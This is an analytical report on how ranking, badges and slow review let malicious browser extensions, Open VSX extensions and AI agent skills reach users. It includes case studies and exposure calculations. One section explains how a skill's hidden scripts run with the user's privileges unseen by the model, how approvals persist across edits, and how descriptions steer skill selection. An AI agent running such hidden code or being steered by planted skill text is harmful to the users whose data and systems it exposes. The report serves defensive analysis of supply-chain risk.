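# How ranking, featuring and slow review spread malicious extensions, packages and agent skills

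## How extension marketplaces rank, feature and review what they list

A software marketplace is a public catalogue from which people, or programs acting for them, install add-ons written by outside developers. The Chrome Web Store offers extensions for Google's browser, npm and PyPI hold code packages for JavaScript and Python programmers, and Google and Apple run stores for phone apps. Since late 2025, new catalogues have offered "skills" for AI agents. Programmers usually call a catalogue of packages or skills a "registry".

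Some items that outside developers submit to a marketplace are malicious. For example, they steal passwords or install other software without the user's knowledge. The marketplace operator affects how many people these items reach by ordering search results and featuring selected items with a badge or a prominent place. It also reviews items, using automated checks or human reviewers, and can block them. Here, exposure means the number of users or machines that receive a malicious version before the marketplace blocks it.

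### From upload to removal

The Chrome Web Store is a convenient example because Google documents each stage of its process. The developer uploads a package, along with the description, screenshots and statement of privacy practices that will make up its public page, or listing. Since August 2026, an automated test has checked at upload that the package installs, and each publisher account has been limited to two extensions by default, according to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026).

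Review comes next, before anyone can install the item. Every submission goes through automated checks, and some also go to a human reviewer. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* gives the usual wait as a few days and the longest as a few weeks. Reviewers may look harder at new developers, new extensions, large code changes and requests for dangerous permissions, such as access to every site the user visits. Google applies the same system to all submissions, however many users an extension has. Microsoft (2025) announced that software picks certain extensions in the store for its Edge browser for a faster queue. User adoption is one of the criteria, so popularity can shorten the wait for review as well as help an item to be seen.

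Once an extension is public, the Chrome Web Store ranks it using a formula that includes user ratings and usage figures, such as downloads against uninstalls over time, according to Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*. Search also uses the text of the listing, which the developer writes. Google does not verify that ratings and reviews are authentic, according to its *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, though it removes those that break its terms. Google advises developers who want to get into a curated collection to promote their listings independently so that they start to rise in the rankings. Installs gained outside the store can therefore improve an extension's ranking within it.

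Staff choose the items on the home page and in the collections, and developers cannot pay for a place. Visitors can see badges, and developers who hold them may also rank higher in search. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much a badge helps. *Chrome extension installs doubled after getting Featured badge* (Marchenko, 2025) reports that daily installs of a highlighting tool roughly doubled, but this is one developer's experience with no comparison group. Google plans to end its "Featured" badge later in 2026 because, Google says, better baseline review has made it less informative. Microsoft is keeping the equivalent badge in Edge and now updates it every 15 days using more than 60 quality signals (Microsoft, 2026).

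Chrome updates installed extensions automatically. It checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them when the extension is idle, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. Each new version goes through review again, but if a malicious one gets through, it goes out to everyone who already has the extension.

Removal is the last stage, and its effect depends on how Google classifies the problem. For a minor violation, the developer typically has 7 to 30 days to fix it while the extension stays available. For a more serious one, Google takes the listing down at once, which stops new installs, but existing copies keep running. Chrome disables those copies only if the violation remains unresolved for several weeks, and users may switch them back on. Chrome disables an extension on every device, with no way to re-enable it, only for malware and similarly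 extreme cases.

"Slow review" can mean two things. One is a long queue before publication, which exposes nobody to a malicious version while it waits but also delays security fixes. The other is long review latency, the time from the release of a malicious version until the marketplace blocks or removes it. People are exposed during that time. When submissions rise, reducing one delay can increase the other. In April, Benz (2026) reported in *PSA*, a notice to Chrome developers, that a surge of new extensions had lengthened waits. Bay wrote in August that review times were back to their usual level. Microsoft, which attributes the growth to AI-assisted coding, has automated many routine checks and says it has not reduced the checks an extension must pass. Shorter queues help developers, but they could let more malicious versions through if the quicker checks work less well. The announcements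 give no figures on how well those checks work.

### Agent skills and the user's permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using online services. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

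Every skill must contain a file called SKILL.md, which gives a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. A skill for handling PDF files might tell the agent to run a script that extracts the text. At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills. When the user asks for something, the model uses the descriptions to pick the relevant skill and reads that skill's full instructions. It then opens any other files and runs any scripts that the instructions call for. The model receives a script's output but not its code, so a script can copy files or contact a server without the model detecting it.

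Many agents run on the user's computer under the user's account, so a script that the agent starts has the same access as the user, which can include documents, stored passwords and keys to company systems. But Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API and with full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation as an option. The skill format lets an author declare which tools a skill needs, but it does not require products to enforce that declaration.

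Approval makes matters worse because the user approves a skill only once, at installation, and the approval carries over to every later session. It also applies to the skill's identity rather than a particular version, so an edited skill keeps the user's approval. In December 2025 security researchers used this gap to run working ransomware through a skill. By comparison, the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 ran on the plugin provider's servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and had to pass review before publication. Li and colleagues found that the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review before publication.

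A skill also has to be selected twice, first by a person or an agent choosing from the marketplace, and then by the model choosing among the installed skills when a task comes up. The skill's developer writes the description, which matters both times. Anthropic advises skill authors to pay special attention to the name and description because Claude, its model, uses them to decide whether to trigger the skill.

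### How popularity adds to exposure

People often speak of popularity as a single force in these marketplaces, but it can raise exposure by three separate routes.

- **Position.** Items near the top of a list get more views. This would hold even if the marketplace displayed no numbers.
- **Social proof.** A visible count of downloads or stars may persuade a person who is already looking at the listing that others have found the item good. This could happen at any position on the page.
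- **Installed base.** An item with many users delivers a bad update to many machines at once. Nobody has to view or choose anything.

Each route needs a different remedy. Hiding download counts would weaken social proof but would not change the order of results. A better ranking formula would not protect people who receive a malicious update to an extension they already have. Checking updates before release, or delaying their installation, could protect them. The evidence also differs by route. Social proof probably gets the most attention, but *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) found no detectable effect on downloads from adding modest numbers of fake stars and downloads to software packages.

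### Counting the people exposed

Exposure is the sum of the new installs during the review latency and the existing users who take the malicious version as an update:

E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt + U(T)

T is the review latency in days, r(t) is the number of new installs per day at time t after release, and U(T) is the number of existing users whose copies update within T days. U is zero for a brand-new item. Position and social proof affect r, U cannot exceed the installed base, and review determines T.

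In an invented example, a new malicious item gains a steady 10 installs a day. Ten days of latency then expose 100 users, five times the 20 exposed in two days. If installs instead raise the item's rank and the higher rank brings more installs, the rate might start at 10 a day and grow continuously at 50% a day. Exposure after T days of latency is then (10/0.5)(e^(0.5T) − 1).

| Review latency | Users exposed, steady rate | Users exposed, growing rate |
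|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20 | about 34 |
| 10 days | 100 | about 2,950 |

With growth, the same eight extra days multiply exposure by about 86. The table also shows why the added exposure is hard to divide between delay and growth. Starting from the best case of 20 users, the longer delay alone adds 80 and growth alone adds about 14. Together they add about 2,930, most of which occurs only when both are present, so removing either one would prevent nearly all of it. The effect of ranking therefore has to be defined as how many fewer people would have received the item under a different ranking with the same delay. The effect of delay has to be defined in the same way, with the ranking unchanged.

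Real growth levels off. By the tenth day the invented item would be gaining almost 1,500 installs a day, and few niches have that many new users. An item at the top of a list cannot climb any further, and dissatisfied users start to uninstall it. Once the rate flattens, each further day of delay affects the same number of new users as the last, which is still far more than a day's delay affected before the climb.

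A bad update to an established extension spreads differently. In another invented example, an extension has 100,000 users, of whom 90% receive any new version within a day and 99% within two. Cutting the latency from ten days to two would spare at most 1,000 of them. Because automatic updates reach most users in the first hours, faster removal helps far less here than a check before release, which brings T to zero. Faster removal can still limit what the malicious code does afterwards, provided the marketplace also disables the installed copies.

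### Evidence that popularity feeds on itself

The growing rate in the example rests on the assumption that an early lead in installs brings more installs. The best-known experimental support is a study of music downloads, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. The others went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any difference between the worlds in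 how a song fared came from chance and from what people saw of each other's choices.

The two experiments had about 7,000 participants each. In experiment 1, download counts appeared beside the songs in a grid, randomly ordered for each participant. In experiment 2, participants in the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than chance differences among independent listeners would explain. Both effects were larger in experiment 2. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

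Experiment 1 isolates social proof, since the counts were visible but did not affect a song's position. Experiment 2 also ordered the songs by popularity. That ordering is probably the main reason the results differed, but the experiments also ran one after the other, the layout changed from a grid to a column, and the share of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues do not believe that the differences in recruitment had a substantial effect. No group saw songs in order of popularity with the counts hidden, which would have measured the effect of position by itself.

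Participants who saw the counts downloaded about as many songs each as those who did not (1.2 against 1.1 in experiment 1, and 1.4 against 1.5 in experiment 2). Seeing the counts changed which songs people downloaded but barely changed the total. Likewise, when a malicious item climbs a ranking, most of its victims may be people who would otherwise have installed an honest competitor.

*The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (Carare, 2012) used daily data on the 100 best-selling apps in Apple's App Store to estimate how today's rank affects tomorrow's demand. Consumers were willing to pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app without a rank. The effect fell steeply over the first few places but remained economically significant through the first half of the list. This estimate combines the effects of position and social proof, because a place on a bestseller chart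 makes an app more visible and also shows people that others bought it. The data are also well over a decade old.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how a better option can overtake a more popular one. If enough people resist the crowd and choose what is best, others have a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. This requires people who can tell which option is better. Listeners in the music experiment heard a song before they decided whether to download it. Someone who installs a browser extension can find out within minutes whether it works, but a malicious extension may work well while it copies passwords in the background. Its ratings would then reflect the part that works, and its popularity would not be corrected until somebody looked at the code or noticed the theft.

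There is good reason to expect that ranking by popularity can speed up a malicious item's spread, but much weaker evidence for how much it does so in any particular marketplace. Investigators can rarely compare a real incident with what happened in parallel versions of the same marketplace. They usually have a release date, a removal date and a download count, which may itself be fake. It is hard to tell from these records how much of the exposure came from ranking and how much from delay.

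## Featured browser extensions that turned malicious after an update

In July 2025, Koi Security, which sells tools for checking browser extensions, reported on a campaign it named RedDirection, involving 18 Chrome and Edge extensions with about 2.3 million users in total. The extensions, which included weather forecasts, emoji keyboards, dark themes and volume boosters, all worked as advertised. Several had verified or featured status in the Chrome or Edge store. Automatic updates later added the malicious code, in some cases after the extension had been harmless for years.

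### RedDirection and the colour picker

Koi's investigation began with "Color Picker, Eyedropper — Geco colorpick", a Chrome extension that identifies colours on a web page. It had over 100,000 users, more than 800 reviews, a verified badge and featured placement. Its rating was 4.2 out of 5 (Brinkmann, 2025, *Security researchers discovered malicious Chrome extensions*).

The code was clean for years, until an update added a background script that ran whenever the user opened a new page. The script sent the page's address and an identifier for the user to a remote server. If the server sent back a different address, the script redirected the browser to it. The colour picker itself kept working. Koi describes scenarios in which the operators could have sent users to a copy of their bank's login page or to a fake software update, but does not report how often, if ever, they did either.

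The 2.3 million total is the sum of installs for all 18 extensions, so it counts anyone with two of them twice. About 1.7 million of the installs came from the Chrome Web Store, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (2025). Koi gives no dates for the malicious updates, so it is impossible to say how many people installed an extension before it turned malicious and how many installed it afterwards. It is also unclear who made the extensions malicious. The original developers may have planned it, but Malwarebytes reports that researchers suspected someone had taken the extensions over, because they had behaved well for years.

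Part of the campaign may have continued after Koi's report. In 2026, Palo Alto Networks researchers found that an earlier version of Palette Creator, an extension with over 100,000 users, had contacted servers associated with RedDirection, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### ShadyPanda

In December 2025, Koi Security described a larger operation by a group it calls ShadyPanda, whose extensions reached 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users over seven years. That total combines two sets of extensions with different histories.

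About 300,000 of the users had one of five extensions that turned malicious in mid-2024. The best known was Clean Master, which had over 200,000 installs and had gained Featured and Verified status. The group had uploaded three of the five in 2018 and 2019 and run them legitimately for years. After the update, each contacted a server every hour, downloaded whatever JavaScript was there and ran it with full access to the browser. When Koi examined the extensions, that code was recording every site the user visited. It switched to harmless behaviour if anyone opened the browser's developer tools.

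The other 4 million installs belonged to five Edge extensions that the same publisher launched around 2023. WeTab, a replacement for the browser's new-tab page, accounted for 3 million. It sent browsing histories, searches and mouse clicks to servers in China. Koi does not report that any of the five had a badge or began clean. More than nine in ten of ShadyPanda's reported users therefore fall outside the usual account of the case, in which featured extensions gained people's trust and then turned malicious. The Hacker News (2025) cautions that the attackers may have inflated the download counts.

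The group may have turned to its older extensions to avoid being caught as quickly as before. In 2023 it published 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions that inserted affiliate codes, which earn a commission when the user buys something. In early 2024 it began redirecting searches, and the stores caught those extensions within weeks or months. The malicious update to Clean Master and the other four lasted well over a year.

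Koi says the malicious updates got through because stores review an extension at submission and do not watch what happens after approval. But both stores also review updates, so reviewers presumably had a chance to stop the malicious versions and missed it. One reason may be that the worst code was not in the package. Chrome's current extension rules, Manifest V3, forbid extensions from running code fetched from a server. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that this is meant to put all the code where reviewers can see it. But ShadyPanda's extensions carried their own JavaScript interpreter, which let them run downloaded code despite the browser's restrictions.

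### Extensions that changed hands

Anyone who buys an extension can send updates to its users. QuickLens, a tool for searching with images, went up for sale in October 2025, two days after its developer published it. Its Chrome listing showed a new owner on 1 February 2026. On 17 February, when the extension had about 7,000 users, the new owner released a malicious update. The update kept the original features, but it also made the extension remove security settings from the pages users visited and check a server every five minutes for new JavaScript. The extension ran that JavaScript by adding an invisible one-pixel image to each page and attaching the code to the image's loading event. John Tuckner of Annex Security pointed out that a reviewer reading the source files would see only a function that creates images.

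The same developer had made ShotBird, a screenshot tool that received a Featured badge in January 2025. It changed owners in February 2026 and then began showing users a fake Chrome update. Those who followed its instructions installed a program on their computers that recorded what they typed and stole passwords saved in Chrome. ShotBird had only about 800 users more than a year after it received the badge.

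Save Image as Type had over a million users and a Featured badge when it changed hands in November 2025, according to a PCWorld article copied on longform.social. The extension replaced other people's affiliate codes with its own, so that its operator collected their commissions. Okemwa reports in *Microsoft banned this malicious extension* that a Reddit user who examined the extension's stored data found more than 570 target sites. Google disabled the extension in March 2026.

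It is unclear whether the sale caused the problem. TechSpot attributes the malicious code to the new owners and estimates that it had been active for several weeks. But according to Okemwa, Microsoft had removed the extension from the Edge store for the same problem about a year before Google acted. If the Chrome version contained the same code at that time, it was malicious long before the sale.

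### What the badges certify

The Chrome Web Store has had two badges. One of them, Featured, went to extensions that followed Google's technical best practices and met a high standard of design and user experience. According to an earlier version of Google's documentation, Chrome staff evaluated each extension by hand and considered privacy and the quality of the listing. Developers could nominate their own extensions but could not pay for either badge, according to Google's *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges*.

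Google automatically grants the Established Publisher badge to developers who have verified their identity and have a good record of following its policies. New developers need at least a few months to qualify. Almost 75% of extensions in the store qualify, so the badge does little to distinguish one from another. Koi probably means this badge when it calls an extension "verified", since Google's documentation describes no badge of that name.

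An automated system now chooses which extensions get the Featured badge in the Edge store. In 2024, Microsoft's documentation still described a review of each extension by the store's team. Users who point at the badge read that the extension follows all recommended practices and "has been verified". Yet on a page that few users will ever read, Microsoft tells developers that the badge "is not a judgment of safety", then adds the narrower point that an extension without the badge is not necessarily unsafe.

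| | Chrome: Featured | Chrome: Established Publisher | Edge: Featured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Design, user experience and technical practices | Publisher's identity and record | Quality, security, privacy and user experience |
| Who awards it | Chrome staff | Google, automatically | Microsoft, by an automated system |
| Effect on search order | May raise it | May raise it | None stated |
| New badge check after an update | None stated | None stated | At the next periodic evaluation |
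| New badge check after a change of owner | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Neither Google's nor Microsoft's store limits its badge to the version it evaluated. Even with Microsoft's new 15-day cycle, a malicious version could keep a badge for two weeks. Google's Established Publisher badge belongs to the publisher, so after a sale it should depend on the new owner's record, though Google does not state this explicitly.

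Chrome's Featured badge could disappear with or without an update. In *Lost featured badge following recent update* (leadleape..., 2026), a thread on Google's forum for extension developers, several people reported losing the badge after routine updates in April 2026. One had only reorganised the code. Google replied that it had resolved the problem. In *Featured Badge Removed. Can't understand why* (Dewde, 2025), another developer reported losing the badge eight months after the last update. Google evidently reconsidered badges, but developers could not tell why.

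### How much a badge adds to views

Google gives no figures for how its badges affect search ranking. Brinkmann mentions a developer on Reddit who saw an extension's impressions (the number of times it appears on someone's screen) rise by almost 300% after it received the Featured badge. The anecdote is about one extension and, like the doubling of installs that Marchenko reported, has no comparison group. Developers who see no change also have less reason to post about it.

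Vess (2025) wrote in *Featured Badge Removed* that the printing tool PrintFriendly fell from 25th to 3,721st in its Chrome Web Store category after losing its Featured badge. Its popularity is unlikely to have fallen that far in a few weeks, so the badge probably counted heavily in the ranking. But the extension had also dropped out of a collection on the home page, which would have reduced its views, and Vess gives no install figures. Google restored the badge in August 2025 and called the removal an edge case.

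Google could produce much better evidence by comparing views and installs for the extensions that lost their badges in April 2026 with those for similar extensions that updated a few weeks earlier and kept theirs. If the removals came from a fault, as Google's reply suggests, they had little to do with the extensions' quality, so the comparison would be close to a randomised test of the badge's effect.

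### How long removal took

*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) found that Google takes months or even years to remove extensions that break the Chrome Web Store's rules. Of these extensions, 86% were extremely similar to items the store had already vetted, so Google could have caught many of them by comparing new submissions with old ones. But antivirus engines detected only 1% of the extensions Google had flagged as malware, so Google's reviewers still find a lot that standard security software misses.

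The more recent evidence comes from individual cases.

| Extension | Malicious version released | Status in the store | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Master and four others | Mid-2024 | Removed shortly before December 2025 | Well over a year |
| Save Image as Type (Chrome) | By November 2025, possibly much earlier | Removed March 2026 | About four months, or over a year |
| QuickLens | 17 February 2026 | Removed by March 2026 | Six weeks at most |
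| ShotBird | After its transfer in February 2026 | Still available in March 2026 | Unknown |

These removal times are not typical, because security companies write about extensions that got through, not malicious updates that Google blocked or removed within hours. Some published durations are also longer than the period of harm. For example, ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that some extensions in a campaign called GhostPoster had been active since 2020, but an extension can be active for years before it turns malicious.

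In several cases the stores acted quickly once somebody had publicly identified the malware, though detection seems to have taken far longer than removal. Some RedDirection extensions were still available on 8 July 2025, and most had gone by the next day. WeTab was live when Koi published its ShadyPanda report at the start of December, and within two weeks Microsoft said it had removed every extension identified as malicious. But Google acted on Save Image as Type about a year after Microsoft did, which suggests the two companies do not reliably share or follow each other's decisions.

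A removed extension can also return to the store. Google took down an AI sidebar extension with over 300,000 installs after researchers caught it copying people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. By August 2026 it was back, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Its operator had released a clean version in July, then one with 21 added lines of malicious code. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that hundreds of users a day were getting the malicious version. Most of the growth came from new installs after the relisting, followed by automatic updates. Relisting an extension can therefore expose new users even if few of its earlier users remain.

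### How far featuring was to blame

Koi argues that verified status and featured placement amplified the malware's reach. This is plausible, but the effect was indirect. As far as anyone has shown, the extensions were clean when they received their badges. The badges helped harmless extensions gain users, and malicious updates later reached all of those users at once.

Suppose an extension gains 50 users a day for two years, then receives a badge that doubles the rate to 100 a day for another two years. Ignoring uninstalls, it then has 109,500 users, compared with 73,000 without the badge. A malicious update now reaches all 109,500 users and stays in the store for 500 days, during which the extension keeps its badge and gains another 50,000 users.

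| Change | Users exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 159,500 |
| No badge at any time | 98,000 |
| Removal soon after the update has spread | about 109,500 |
| Review blocks the update | 0 |

Even if the badge doubled installs, it would account for less than 40% of the exposure in this case. Faster removal would prevent about 30% of the exposure, and blocking the update would prevent all of it. The badge's share would be larger if the extension had been featured from the start, and close to zero if most people found it through links from other sites.

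In April 2025, John Tuckner flagged 35 suspicious Chrome extensions with over 4 million installs, at least 10 of which had a Featured badge. Knutsson (2025), in *Browser extensions put millions of Google Chrome users at risk*, reports that none of the 35 appeared in the store's search, so people could reach them only through a direct link. While they were hidden, a better search position could not have helped them, but the badge might still have reassured people who followed a link to the listing.

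Google chose well-made extensions, which tend to gain users anyway, so a badge and a large audience will often go together even if the badge adds little. To measure the badge's effect, researchers would need each extension's daily installs before and after Google featured it, along with the date of the malicious update. Koi's reports do not include these. For RedDirection, they do not even divide the 2.3 million users between extensions with badges and those without.

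Featuring probably increased the number of victims, perhaps substantially for some extensions, but I think the larger failure was in the review of updates. A badge may do more harm if it stays after the malicious version comes out, because it then directly helps recruit new users. Clean Master was available for well over a year after it turned malicious, but The Hacker News says only that Google had featured it "at one point", so it is unclear whether it still had the badge during that time.

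### The stores' replies and later rules

Google confirmed in December 2025 that none of the ShadyPanda extensions on Koi's list were still live in its store. Microsoft said it removes prohibited content, and may end a publisher's agreement, when it becomes aware of violations. Both replies appear in *Malicious browser extensions hit 4.3M users* (Knutsson, 2025). Neither company explained how the malicious updates had passed review.

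Google's later decision to end the Featured badge will remove one source of misplaced trust, although the company did not give malware as a reason. Google wants users to rely on ratings instead, and Bay wrote that ratings will now give more weight to recent reviews. This should help users notice when an update breaks an extension or fills it with advertisements, but it will help less with an extension like Geco, which still picked colours correctly after it turned malicious.

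Since August 2026, Google has also enforced a rule that developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation. Walton (2026), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, announced it together with a ban on collecting data an extension does not need for its stated purpose. Someone who intends to steal data will not disclose it, but the rules give Google clearer grounds for removal. ShadyPanda's first campaign put 20 extensions on Chrome from one account. The new default limit of two per publisher might have hindered that campaign, unless the group had opened more accounts, but it would not stop anyone from buying one popular extension.

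Microsoft's faster review queue could help such a buyer. The criteria Microsoft listed in 2025 include regular updates and a history of submissions with no failures, both of which a patient attacker can build up or acquire. Microsoft also requires extensions in this queue to meet its security standards, but it does not say whether a new owner inherits the previous owner's access to the queue.

None of these changes requires a fresh review when an extension is sold. Make Tech Easier points out that users are not notified either, so they would have to keep checking the listing to learn that someone else now controls the updates.

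## A fake Solidity extension that outranked the real one on Open VSX

In June 2025, a blockchain developer from Russia lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The extension had no useful function in any version, unlike the browser extensions in the RedDirection campaign, which had gained their users while they were still harmless. It could spread only through new installs, so its place in the search results mattered more.

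The developer used Cursor, an AI code editor based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Kaspersky's *How installing a fake extension from Open VSX led to cryptocurrency theft* explains that Microsoft's licence reserves its extension marketplace for Visual Studio products. Cursor and similar editors therefore rely on Open VSX, a public registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Open VSX's vetting was less strict than Microsoft's at the time.

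### The search and the theft

The security company's researchers examined a copy of the victim's disk and published the details in Securelist's *Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*. The victim, a developer, was careful about security and had installed the operating system only a few days earlier. He searched for "solidity" to find an extension that colours Solidity code to make it easier to read. The results included a fake called "Solidity Language", whose description the attackers had copied from the real extension.

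| | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Position in results | 4th | 8th |
| Downloads shown | 54,000 | 61,000 |
| Last updated | 15 June 2025 | 30 May 2025 |

According to Securelist, he clicked the first result with a significant number of downloads. The fake extension's position and download count both seem to have influenced him. He reached it before the real extension, and the count, which was probably inflated, made it look established.

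The extension did not colour any code. The developer took this for a bug and carried on working. Meanwhile, the extension fetched a script that installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. The attackers used it to install a backdoor and a program that collects data from browsers, email programs and cryptocurrency wallets. They then obtained his wallet passphrases and emptied the wallets.

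Open VSX removed the fake on 2 July, about two months after its publication and after several groups of researchers had detected it. Because the fake was malicious from the start, removing it earlier would have prevented every later install, including this one if the removal had come before the search. The delay also gave the attackers time to release the 15 June update, which made the fake look newer than the real extension.

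### How Open VSX scores relevance

By default, the Open VSX website sorts search results by relevance. The project's own guide for operators, Open VSX, describes a score with three main inputs: user ratings, the download count and the publication date of the version, with newer versions scoring higher. The software gives each input a weight, w, adds the results and multiplies the total by a verification factor, f:

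relevance = f × (w₁ × rating + w₂ × downloads + w₃ × recency)

For an unverified publisher, f is 0.5 by default. "Unverified" means that the publisher is not a member of the extension's namespace (the publisher name in its identifier), or that the namespace has no owner. It does not refer to any check of the code. By default, Open VSX also halves the scores of extensions that their developers have marked as deprecated (no longer recommended).

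The default weights are all 1.0, but operators can change them. In 2023 the public registry appears to have favoured recency much more strongly. The bug report *Searching for exact ID is not reliable* (filiptronicek, 2023) describes a search for the Jupyter extension's exact identifier that returned CodeStream first. Jupyter had about 800,000 downloads and CodeStream about 5,000, but CodeStream's latest version was two weeks newer. Another participant suggested that the newer release was the reason, and the discussion quotes weights of 0.2 for rating, 1.0 for downloads and 3.0 for recency. Text matching may also have contributed, since typing the identifier with a slash instead of a dot gave the right result.

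The Eclipse Foundation may have changed these weights since. Securelist listed the same inputs in July 2025 but gave no weights. The software had reached version 1.4.0 by November 2026, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX*.

### How sixteen days can outweigh 7,000 downloads

The 2023 discussion quotes the sum but not the way the software scales each input, so a worked example needs some assumptions:

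- Downloads run from 0 to 1 in proportion to the most downloaded extension, which has 10 million. This is a plausible size, since Ecosyste.ms' *redhat/java* lists 14.7 million downloads for a popular Java extension in February 2026.
- Recency runs from 0, for a version 2,000 days old, to 1, for a version published today.
- The search takes place on 20 June 2025.
- The two extensions have the same rating and the same verification status, so neither affects the order.

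The download counts and update dates are actual values, and the weights are from 2023. On 20 June, the fake's latest version was 5 days old and the real extension's was 21 days old.

| | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads × 1.0 | 0.0054 | 0.0061 |
| Recency × 3.0 | 2.9925 | 2.9685 |
| Total | 2.9979 | 2.9746 |

The real extension's 7,000 extra downloads add 0.0007 to its score, while the fake's 16 days of extra freshness add 0.0240, about 34 times as much. One day of freshness counts for as much as 15,000 downloads. On these assumptions, the fake could have cancelled the real extension's download lead by publishing a version half a day after the real one's latest.

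The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the top extension had 10 million downloads. With the other assumptions unchanged, the fake would outrank the real extension as long as the top one had more than about 290,000 downloads, and Jupyter already had far more than that in 2023. The fake would also rank higher if all three weights were 1.0, or if the software used the logarithm of the download count.

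It is less safe to assume that the two extensions had equal ratings and equal verification. If the software divides the star rating by five, a rating about 0.6 stars higher would have put the real extension back in front. Verification could have mattered far more, because if only the fake had been unverified, its total would have fallen to about 1.5, and no update could have made up the difference. So either verification did not favour the real extension, or something outside this score raised the fake's rank.

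The attackers may have gained from their choice of publisher name as well as from the date, because the code quoted in 2023 also checks for publisher names that begin with the search term. A search for "solidity" would match the fake's publisher, "solidityai", but not the real extension's, "juanblanco". Securelist does not mention this, and the effect is hard to estimate without knowing how much weight the match carried.

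### The successor with two million downloads

The day after the removal, the attackers published another fake. This time they copied the real extension's name, "solidity", and used the publisher name "juanbIanco", with a capital I in place of the lowercase l. The two letters look identical in Cursor's font. The new fake showed about two million downloads, while the real extension showed 61,000.

Yet it appeared eighth in Cursor, just below the real extension. With a newer date and more than 30 times the downloads, it should have ranked well above the real one under the assumptions above. Perhaps the verification factor lowered its rank, or it ranked lower because its publisher name no longer began with "solidity". Cursor may also have ordered the results differently from the Open VSX website. People who saw the two listings side by side may still have found its two million apparent downloads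 persuasive.

Koi attributes the $500,000 theft to a group it calls WhiteCobra, and in September 2025 it published parts of a plan it had recovered from them. Operators were to start a script immediately after publishing an extension and leave it running until the extension showed 50,000 downloads, as "social proof". They were also to use thousands of residential internet connections, presumably so that the downloads would seem to come from different people. The first fake's 54,000 downloads fit this plan, as do the more than 54,000 that Bankless' *The Contractshark in Cursor* reports for the extension that emptied Ethereum developer Zak Cole's wallet in August 2025.

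These counts make it impossible to say how many people installed the fakes and hard to judge how well the deception worked. The randomised study by Shen and colleagues found no detectable effect from modest fake counts, but the counts here were large and appeared beside the real extension the fake imitated.

### Why a registry rewards recency

A recent update is a sign that an extension is still maintained and probably works with current editors. Download totals only rise, so unless the ranking also accounts for recent updates, an abandoned extension can stay above its replacement for years. In *Respecting OpenVSX deprecated extensions*, the maintainer of an extension for the writing tool Vale describes this happening in Cursor. A long-deprecated version still had more installs than the current one, and people who installed it kept reporting compatibility problems.

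Install counts can also include installs that users didn't choose. *Plugin search*, by jeangalea, gives an example from the WordPress plugin directory in 2026. The hosting company SiteGround automatically installed its AI plugin on more than a million customers' sites, and the plugin then ranked second for "ai agent" with a rating of 1.3 stars.

An update date is easier to manipulate than a download count. Publishing a new version can take a minute, whereas faking 50,000 downloads takes a script and a supply of internet addresses. An attacker can publish another version whenever the date starts to age, while a finished extension that needs no changes falls in the rankings. Worse, a recency bonus sends people towards the versions that users and researchers have had the least time to examine. If the registry relies on reports after publication, the bonus is largest when a malicious version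 is least likely to have been caught.

The Luanti game platform rewards recent use instead. Under Luanti's *Top Packages Algorithm*, each unique download adds one point to a package's score, and the accumulated points shrink by a fifteenth every day, so half are gone after about ten days. Each review adds or subtracts 100 points. A new version adds no points unless people download it. Luanti counts only one download per internet address per package, which would stop a simple script, but WhiteCobra's plan to use thousands of addresses could still get around this limit.

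### How Cursor ranks extensions now

Cursor's marketplace is a copy of Open VSX that updates periodically, so new versions take time to appear, according to company staff in *Extension not searchable / stuck on old version in Cursor Marketplace*. Removals could also be delayed unless Cursor handles them separately, which would leave its users exposed for longer.

Cursor determines the order of results itself. In *Order of extensions*, staff say that search prioritises exact matches of a name or identifier, extensions from Cursor's developer, Anysphere, and publishers who have proved to Open VSX that they control a web domain. It also favours a short list of trusted publishers, and extensions over six months old with more than 10,000 downloads. Within each priority level, it sorts by downloads.

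The age rule reverses the advantage that helped the first fake, which was only about two months old. But the successor might rank higher than it did in 2025. Its name matched the search exactly, and if downloads counted before age, its two million would put it above the real extension, which had 61,000. The staff do not specify how the criteria combine.

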